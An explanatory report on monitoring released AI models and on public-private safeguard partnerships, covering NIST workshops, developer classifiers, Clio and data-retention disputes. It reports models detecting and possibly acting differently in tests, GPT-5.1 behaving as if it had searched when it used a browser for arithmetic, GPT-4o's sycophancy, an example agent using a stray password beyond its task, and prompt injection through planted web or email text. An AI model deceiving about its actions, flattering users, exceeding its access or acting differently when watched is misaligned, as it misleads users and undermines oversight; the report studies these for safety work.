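# Monitoring Released AI Models for Harm, and Public-Private Partnerships for AI Safeguards

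## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why is testing before release not enough?

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system, its use or its effects after the system is in at least partial operation. Examples include a company scanning chat logs for signs of fraud and a hospital checking each month whether its transcription software still gets drug names right. People monitor released systems largely to find emerging harms, which appear in use and were either unforeseen or unmeasured before release. The findings guide the choice of safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model.

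The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, gives a detailed account of monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It counts "any type of measurement" as monitoring, continuous or not, once a system is in operation. To keep the task manageable, it covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out things like economic trends. The wider definition above also includes effects, because a harm to a person may leave no trace inside the system that caused it.

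The authors worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US administration's official term for AI since late September 2026, and in federal documents it implies no particular level of ability.

### What tests before release miss

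Before releasing a model, developers (the companies that train models) run it on prepared questions and tasks and score the results. They also use red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. These tests are useful because testers can try dangerous requests that might not appear in ordinary use for months. But the tests are much weaker evidence of how often the model will fail or cause harm among real users.

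Testing before release can miss failures by chance. A language model usually generates text through weighted random draws, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026. If each user had one conversation a week,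 that failure would occur about 120 times a week.

Adding test prompts helps only if they resemble real use, and most do not. Williams and colleagues describe typical test sets as a mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts and real ones chosen for their difficulty. Real use also changes. Usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) show people bringing a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time, so a test set that matched last year's use would already be out of date. Deliberate misuse is even harder to predict. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the methods for anticipating it immature, because what a model can do depends on the wording of prompts and on the tools and systems around it. They also say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

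Those surrounding tools also matter for honest users. A model's performance may change when someone connects it to a web browser or a calculator, or uses it in a new setting, as Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. OpenAI encountered a small example of this with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking", and a test of the model without its browser could not have revealed it.

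Another problem is that tests are recognizable as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. For each type of conventional test, it labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

There is less evidence that models behave differently in tests than that they can tell tests from real use. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a possible test. Models may act more safely when they suspect a test, or they may suspect one more often in tasks where the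 danger is obvious. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the suspicion was not assigned at random. The researchers also saw no systematic influence of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model noted in its reasoning that the correct response in a simulated test might be to refuse, then carried out a risky pour anyway.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that test results from such models can still be informative but support narrower claims about behaviour after release, which seems about right. Developers can at least measure how bad the problem is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check, in which the developer compares how often the model's responses mention a test during safety tests and in real traffic. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that the scenarios are contrived. Beam's two rates were similar except on attempts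 to talk the model past its safeguards, where a somewhat higher rate in the tests was to be expected.

OpenAI has tried to close the gap between testing and real use by building a test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took old conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers used the rates to forecast how often each kind would occur after release. The forecasts did well in some respects. For the kinds of misbehaviour covered by both this test and OpenAI's older collection of difficult prompts, the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time when the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for the older collection. The test would also have caught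 calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out.

For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst miss was calculator hacking again, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. The researchers trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live product.

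Agents make testing before release harder. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task with little supervision, and it may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. A tester who lets an unreleased model act on live systems risks causing the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' replies. Given enough context, it produced simulations that a third model could not reliably distinguish from real tool use. Tests will probably improve, but this kind relies on records of real use, which a developer has only if it monitors the models it has already released.

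### Who can see what

Different parties hold those records, depending on how a model reaches the public. With software that ranks job applications, for example, the developer of the underlying model knows how it trained and tested the model but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. A cloud host runs the model on its servers and sees the volume of traffic, though customers often expect it not to read the contents. The deployer, which built the model into a hiring product, holds the CVs and the scores. The user is the recruiter, who sees a ranked list. The applicant is a bystander, one of the "affected people" in Stein and Dunlop's scheme, and gets a rejection letter that may not mention AI, so applicants are the least likely to find out if the model marks down certain names.

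One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also provides the application, so it can see nearly everything except what users do with the answers. When another firm builds the product, the developer knows much less unless that firm monitors use and passes the information back. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that employers do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts.

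Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's view. If they use private hardware, there is also no outside host to record what the model does. One workshop participant called these models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the information that exists after release into three kinds:

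- **Model integration and use**: which companies and industries build on which models, and how heavily. Hosts usually hold this.
- **Application use**: what people do with a product, for instance how much of a chatbot's traffic concerns medical questions, or how often it calls on a web browser. Application developers usually hold this.
- **Incidents and impacts**: accidents, near-misses and wider effects such as changes in employment. Much of this comes from observation outside the companies.

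Their main argument is that somebody has to link the three. Nobody can tell whether fifty complaints about a hiring product are alarming or trivial without knowing how many applications it handled. They also can't tell where else to look without knowing which other products run on the same model.

Usage data is hard to share because figures broken down by industry would interest competitors and chat logs are private. Requiring a company to report misuse also gives it a reason to detect less of it. Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should take the lead, since they can compel reporting and pay for follow-up. Their position paper relies more on analogies with other industries than on trials with AI.

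### How NIST maps the field

Rao and colleagues studied the subject from the perspective of practitioners. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. The team also reviewed 87 papers, up from an initial 23, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme. The team identified six categories of monitoring from this material, which the table lists with an invented everyday example of each.

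| Category | NIST's question, in brief | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | After a model update, a shop's assistant starts making up the returns policy. |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | A bank's chatbot stalls every payday. |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Pupils accept an AI tutor's wrong answers because the explanations sound sure. |
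| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Hidden text in an email makes an office assistant forward private files. |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | A clinic's note-taking software keeps recordings for longer than the law allows. |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Many employers rank CVs with one model, and the same people fail everywhere. |

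The categories overlap, as the authors acknowledge. The email in the fourth row is a security problem that may also break a privacy law.

The main finding is that practitioners agree monitoring is necessary but lack validated methods and shared terms for it. One participant found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know where to report a model's misbehaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Who should monitor, and how often, were also open questions ("Does continuous really mean continuous?").

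Some of the barriers are commercial. Participants reported that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Others concern privacy, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems affect each other.

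All of this is testimony from people interested enough to attend, recorded in the organisers' notes, so it does not measure how many companies monitor well or badly. The reading also stopped in June 2025, a long time ago in this field, and some tools have surely improved since. But the basic gap was still open in November 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a later meeting with more than 400 participants, still lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work, along with deciding which responsibilities fall to developers, deployers and users.

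### Incidents, near-misses and breaches

Shared terms matter most when something goes wrong, because different kinds of event require different investigations. A security team will look for an intruder even when the event didn't involve one.

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or broke its limits, and a near-miss is an event that could easily have become an incident. A narrower term, "control incident", comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A control incident is an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an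 attacker directed the action.

Suppose a company assigns an agent to repair one program, and the agent finds a stray password and uses it to open an unrelated payroll database. This is a control incident. If a network filter had blocked the attempt, it would probably count as a control near-miss.

Now suppose the agent entered the same database because it followed an instruction that a criminal had planted on a web page. NIST, NSA and CISA treat this action as instructed, so they class the event with ordinary security breaches. They call an event a control incident if the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident if a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If the payroll database in the first case belonged to another company, that company has had a security breach, even though no human attacked it. Many incidents are neither. For example,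 a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug may do serious harm without any breach and without exceeding any limit on its task.

NIST has begun to divide its work in a similar way. In workshop slides from May 2026, it proposed one set of guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on harm to national security and public safety.

### What a public-private partnership means

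A public-private partnership for safeguards is an arrangement in which government and companies each contribute expertise, access or authority that the other lacks to a safeguard they share. For example, a developer can read its own logs but may need expert knowledge of nuclear weapons from a government agency, which may have no access to those logs. In one such partnership, a company and a US agency built a classifier in 2025 to flag concerning nuclear conversations. A classifier is an automated system that labels content, in this case as concerning or benign.

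Some forms of cooperation are looser. In May 2026 NIST (2026) described CAISI as industry's primary contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, and CAISI red-teams companies' AI agents on a voluntary basis. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority, from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. A partnership may include both, but filing only the notices the law requires does not make a company part of one.

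## How do developers watch the use of their own models?

A developer that runs its own model could in principle read everything people type into it, but there is far too much text, so developers use software to sort it and pass a small part to staff. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, does this. Classifiers check conversations as they happen, other programs look for patterns within an account or across many accounts, and people investigate the cases that look serious. OpenAI's system has similar parts.

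### From live checks to investigators

Anthropic's real-time classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. Some read the user's message, and others read the reply as the model writes it, which lets the system stop a harmful answer partway through. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, the system can add to Claude's standing instructions to steer the response. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from responding at all.

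Developers can use a simpler tool, hash-matching, to detect known illegal images. Anthropic computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image and compares it with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also uses hash-matching, alongside classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Hash-matching takes little computing power and is rarely wrong, but it finds only material that someone has already catalogued.

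Classifiers cost more, since Anthropic's have to process trillions of tokens (word fragments). Developers can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what looks suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system that adds probes to this arrangement. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so developers don't have to run a second large model on the same text. The system needed less than a fortieth as much extra computation as a single classifier that read each exchange, and about an eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

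Live checks also have to be fast, so Anthropic backs them with more powerful offline classifiers that search past traffic for attempts to defeat the safeguards. These classifiers run too late to stop an answer, but their findings can lead to a ban or a better live classifier.

Some misuse is visible only over time. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing a website or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. Developers can't tell which from one request, so they also look at the account. They can count how often it sets off the classifiers, and Anthropic compares its activity with typical use to spot unusual spikes. Counting flags doesn't help much with a click farm, because a classifier scores each interaction separately and even ten thousand harmless-looking clicks produce no flags.

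*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic monitors a feature it had launched that lets Claude operate a computer. The company expected harms that it could not list in advance. A model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern of use, assigning a level of harm and citing the interactions that support it.

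The team also instructed the model to flag overtly harmful uses that were not on its list of harms. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved.

Those percentages apply to summaries of single interactions. The account-level reports involve more inference, and Sumers and colleagues give no numbers for them, saying only that in their experience the reports were "highly reliable". The check behind that judgement was not very independent, because reviewers read the report first and looked at the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it suggested a violation. That can catch false alarms, but it reveals little about the accounts whose reports wrongly looked innocent.

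A human reviewer reads the report, then the prompts it cites and a random sample of the others, and decides whether to warn or ban the user. OpenAI has a comparable team for conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes the company's description of "a small team trained on our usage policies" that can ban accounts. These reviewers may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, for privacy reasons.

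Threat-intelligence teams often start with leads from outside the company's traffic. Anthropic's investigators watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and check reports from other companies against their own records. If a security firm publishes details of a fraud ring, the investigators can search for accounts that match them. The companies publish some of the results, and OpenAI counts its threat-intelligence reports among its transparency measures. Its October 2025 report covered more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Dataconomy (2025).

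These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and other companies can learn from them what to look for. They don't reliably show how common the misuse is, because the company chooses which cases to publish, and a rise from 40 networks to 80 could mean twice as much abuse or twice as many investigators.

### Why most flags are false

Developers need so many layers partly because serious misuse is rare. When nearly all use is harmless, most of what even a very good classifier flags is a false alarm.

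Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. A classifier has a detection rate of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the harmful conversations, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. On average it will flag 9.5 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is only about 1%. In general, if *b* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

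precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Now add a second check that reads only the flagged conversations. It keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations left | Harmless conversations left | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 9.5 | about 1,000 | about 1% |
| After the second check | 9.0 | about 10 | about 47% |

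A reviewer would now find real harm in nearly half of the cases. However, the two checks together catch about 90% of the harmful conversations, down from 95%.

The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. The second check helps this much only if it is good at recognising the first one's mistakes. If both are language models with similar training, both may wrongly flag the same innocent chemistry question. If the second check let through 10% of the false flags, about 100 would remain and precision would be about 8%. Precision depends just as much on how rare the harm is. With 1,000 harmful conversations per million, the first classifier alone would reach a precision of about 49%.

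If ChatGPT has 1.2 billion conversations a week, as assumed earlier, the first classifier in this example would wrongly flag about 1.2 million of them. The second check would reduce that number to about 12,000, which a large team could perhaps read.

A false flag in a review queue wastes some staff time and takes away some of the user's privacy. In a live system, it can also keep the user from getting an answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an example from June 2026, when asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade for the writer. The same question later got a normal response, and Anthropic said it was working to reduce such errors.

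Developers can estimate a false-positive rate by reading a sample of flagged conversations and counting the harmless ones, provided they know roughly how much of their total traffic is harmless. The detection rate is much harder to measure because it depends on how many harmful conversations were never flagged. Anthropic's overview of its safeguards gives neither number, but the company has another tool that can search unflagged traffic for harmful conversations.

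### How Clio works

Classifiers look for harms that someone has already named, whereas Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", looks for whatever people are doing with the model. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it as a way for Anthropic to study millions of conversations without staff reading them. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on *Clio* (2024), the company's announcement accompanying the paper.

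The paper shows how the system processes several conversations from a public dataset. In one, a user wants a social media caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing.

1. **Facets.** Clio extracts attributes of each conversation, which the researchers call facets. A simple program counts the number of turns, while a model identifies the language or writes a short summary of the request. Here the summary says that the user wants a post about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
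2. **Clusters.** A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then divides the embeddings into *k* groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of *k* central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats. Depending on the amount of data, *k* can run into the thousands. Anthropic keeps its exact values secret for security reasons.
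3. **Cluster summaries.** Claude reads 50 summaries from a cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then writes a name and a two-sentence description. The outside examples help it find a name that sets the cluster apart. The caption request ends up in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
4. **Hierarchy.** Claude proposes broader categories, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best parent, and renames each parent to fit what it received. It repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. The caption cluster passes through a category for social media content and ends under digital marketing.

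Each level of the hierarchy has fewer clusters than the one below, by roughly the same factor. For *L* levels, the target ratio of each level to the one below is (*n*<sub>top</sub>/*n*<sub>base</sub>)<sup>1/(*L*−1)</sup>. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)<sup>1/2</sup>, or one tenth, so the middle level has 100. An analyst can start with the 10 broad topics and open the ones that look interesting, or colour a map of all the clusters by language, growth or apparent harm. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

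The research version of Clio has four safeguards to keep users' private information from analysts. The model that summarises a conversation is told to leave out private information, and so is the model that describes a cluster. Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private details.

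The size threshold protects people whom a topic alone could identify. If three employees of a small firm all asked about its unannounced merger, removing their names would not be enough, so Clio should drop the whole cluster. The paper's definition of private information therefore includes facts that point to a 15-person business or a village of 100 people.

To test the barriers, the researchers had a model rate the privacy of the material at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. The rating model had scored 98% on a separate test with known answers. These results are encouraging, but they don't guarantee privacy. The researchers say they could not easily apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a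 result can reveal about any one person.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three research groups used the tool to study their own questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London then tested the protections by spending two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They did not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

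Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether Clio describes conversations correctly. They generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and was more than 92% accurate in every language. On a second set, covering 18 kinds of harmful or unethical request, it was 84% accurate. The researchers partly attribute the lower score to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably affected both the analysis and the quality of the artificial chats.

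The 94% figure measures only how well Clio sorts chats into known categories, because the researchers gave it the correct list of broad topics for this test. Clio's main advantage is that it can find categories nobody listed. The researchers tested this by looking over the results, which they judged sensible apart from a few awkward groupings. Claude also wrote the test chats, and real users' chats are surely messier.

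Checks on real conversations partly make up for this. Staff compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

For safety work, such as detecting coordinated abuse, Anthropic uses a different version of Clio from the one it uses for research. The safety version omits the size thresholds and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms this distinction. "Privacy-preserving" is therefore a fair description of the research version, but the safety version is closer to ordinary investigation with strict limits on who may see the results.

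In September 2024 Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff with permission to read the conversations investigated the accounts, concluded that one operation was running them to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster consisted of sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt, and staff removed those accounts too, for coordinated abuse. In a third investigation, they found accounts reselling access to Claude.

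A classifier that judges conversations one at a time would have had little evidence in the spam case. Clio could find the spam because it groups requests by meaning and shows how many accounts are behind each group. It does not ban anyone automatically; staff have to check, because a cluster about search-engine keywords might also include honest shopkeepers.

**Checking the classifiers.** Developers can also use Clio to look for mistakes in the other layers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations, had Claude rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, and compared each cluster's average rating with how often the existing classifiers had flagged conversations in that cluster. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

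The disagreements were more useful. The classifiers had wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about security, combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons, and requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details. But they had flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content. Claude may have refused the requests they missed.

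This comparison uses Claude's own ratings as the correct answers. Those ratings matched human ones fairly well in a sample of 200 conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, the comparison would not reveal a blind spot that Claude and the classifiers share.

**Weaknesses.** Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is of little use for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. The 10 harmful conversations in the earlier example might be scattered over 10 clusters and go unnoticed. Clio also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

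It can also make things look worse than they are. In its guidance for the outside researchers, Anthropic warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation, even ordinary ones, if the question requires one. The instructions for naming clusters add to this problem by encouraging explicit descriptions of harm. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results for one question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. Such errors are hard to catch because, to protect privacy, the research version doesn't let anyone read the conversations behind a cluster.

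### Where the developer's view ends

All these methods depend on the developer having the text, and they work best when each account belongs to one user. When another company builds a product on the model, thousands of its customers may appear as one account, which makes account-level signals less clear. When a model runs on a cloud service, the cloud company may hold the records instead of the developer. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, when a business uses one of the most capable Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the stored conversations stay with the cloud company.

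When an open-weight model runs on somebody else's hardware, the developer cannot ban accounts or search logs, and no classifier runs unless the operator installs one. Commercial hosts can monitor their own customers, but that covers only part of the model's use. Download counts are a very rough guide to how widely a model is used, since one copy may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million users. Developers have to learn about misuse from others, such as victims or security firms.

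Open-weight models also make misuse figures from closed models harder to interpret. If a developer tightens its checks and then finds less misuse, some people may have given up, and others may have switched to an open-weight model that nobody is monitoring.

Even a developer with complete logs can't see harm that happens outside the chat. If a model writes a convincing letter demanding unpaid rent, the log won't show whether the tenant owed anything. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never come back to report the result. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't observe what people do with Claude's answers or establish what they really intended.

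The remaining gap comes from developers' contracts with customers. OpenAI normally logs business use of its API, which lets other companies' software call its models, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Approved customers can have "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and responses after processing them. One exception is that OpenAI keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that a person can review them.

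Live classifiers still work under zero retention because they can check a message before the system discards it. Methods that need stored text are weakened more. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers examined each interaction separately, so they could miss coordination between accounts, or a harmful aim that becomes clear only after several innocent-looking requests. They could also miss an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

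### The dispute over stored conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this gap was too dangerous for its most capable models. From 9 June it required that all their traffic be retained for 30 days, including traffic through cloud hosts. Business customers objected. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A developer's promise to handle data responsibly may not help a hospital or a law firm, because its own duties can forbid it to hand over the files at all.

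Anthropic replied that it can detect large campaigns, such as state espionage or data extortion, only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. It said that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example after an automated flag. The system records every access in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless the system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. It also said it would not train models on the data.

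These limits protect conversations from curious employees better than from outsiders. Outsiders can try to get any conversations a company stores, which is a strong practical argument for storing less. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* asked the court to make the company keep all user content indefinitely. OpenAI fought the demand, calling it an overreach that put users' privacy at risk. The demand affected ordinary ChatGPT subscribers but not API customers with zero retention, whose conversations OpenAI did not have.

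Both companies have since moved towards letting customers hold the data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers. Conversations stay on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across the conversations. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and may share them to appeal.

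Anthropic changed course about two weeks later, after pushback from enterprises, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that analyses a rolling window of traffic, stored in the customer's own cloud account, for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop biological weapons. It sends flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, and some customers could use the models without retention in the meantime.

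This seems a sensible compromise when a thief has stolen a bank's passwords, because the bank and Anthropic both want to stop the thief, and the bank's staff may lawfully read files that Anthropic's staff may not. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, or would rather not know that an employee is. OpenAI's version at least sends the developer a signal in such cases. But most flags for rare harms are false, and a category and a severity level give OpenAI little basis for telling which ones are real.

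After written notice to a particular customer, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Neither company says in its announcement how much more misuse it finds by storing conversations. Anthropic refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in recent months, which supports monitoring in general but doesn't show that storing conversations for 30 days is better than storing them for 7. A count of the cases that investigators could have found only from stored data would help settle this, and the companies could probably publish one without exposing any customer.

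The new options are also for organisations. Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans, so the June rule changed nothing for their users. ChatGPT users can keep their conversations out of training, but as Dataconomy notes, that setting does not stop OpenAI from monitoring them for abuse.

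## Which harms came to light only after release, and who noticed them?

Developers' monitoring uncovered some of the best-known harms of 2025 and 2026, while users, reporters and victims uncovered others. Three delays matter in each case, and a company can be quick at one and slow at another: how long it took someone to notice the harm, how long the developer took to understand that its model was involved, and how long it took for the people affected and the public to hear about it.

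### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model praised users too much and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It praised an absurd business idea and, in a widely shared exchange, congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

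Users noticed almost at once and posted screenshots. OpenAI was following their feedback and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly admitted the problem that day. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. The withdrawal took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

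According to the fuller account, the automated tests had looked good before release, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. If so, the trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because, like the ratings, it largely measured whether users liked the answers.

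People noticed the fault quickly, partly because it was blatant. Everyone got the same update within a few days, so users could compare their experiences. If the model had flattered only people in the middle of a manic episode, users would have shared far fewer screenshots, and those who saw the flattery might have been too pleased with it to complain.

### Distress that few people could see

During 2025, reporters and families described people who had developed delusions over long conversations with ChatGPT or had come to depend on it emotionally. On 4 August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April, and his parents had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone after his death.

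Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while he was alive, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If the complaint is right about the flags, software detected the danger before his parents knew of it, and the failure was in the response to those flags.

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of its users who showed signs of distress. The numbers of people below are those percentages applied to the 800 million weekly users it reported that month.

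| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

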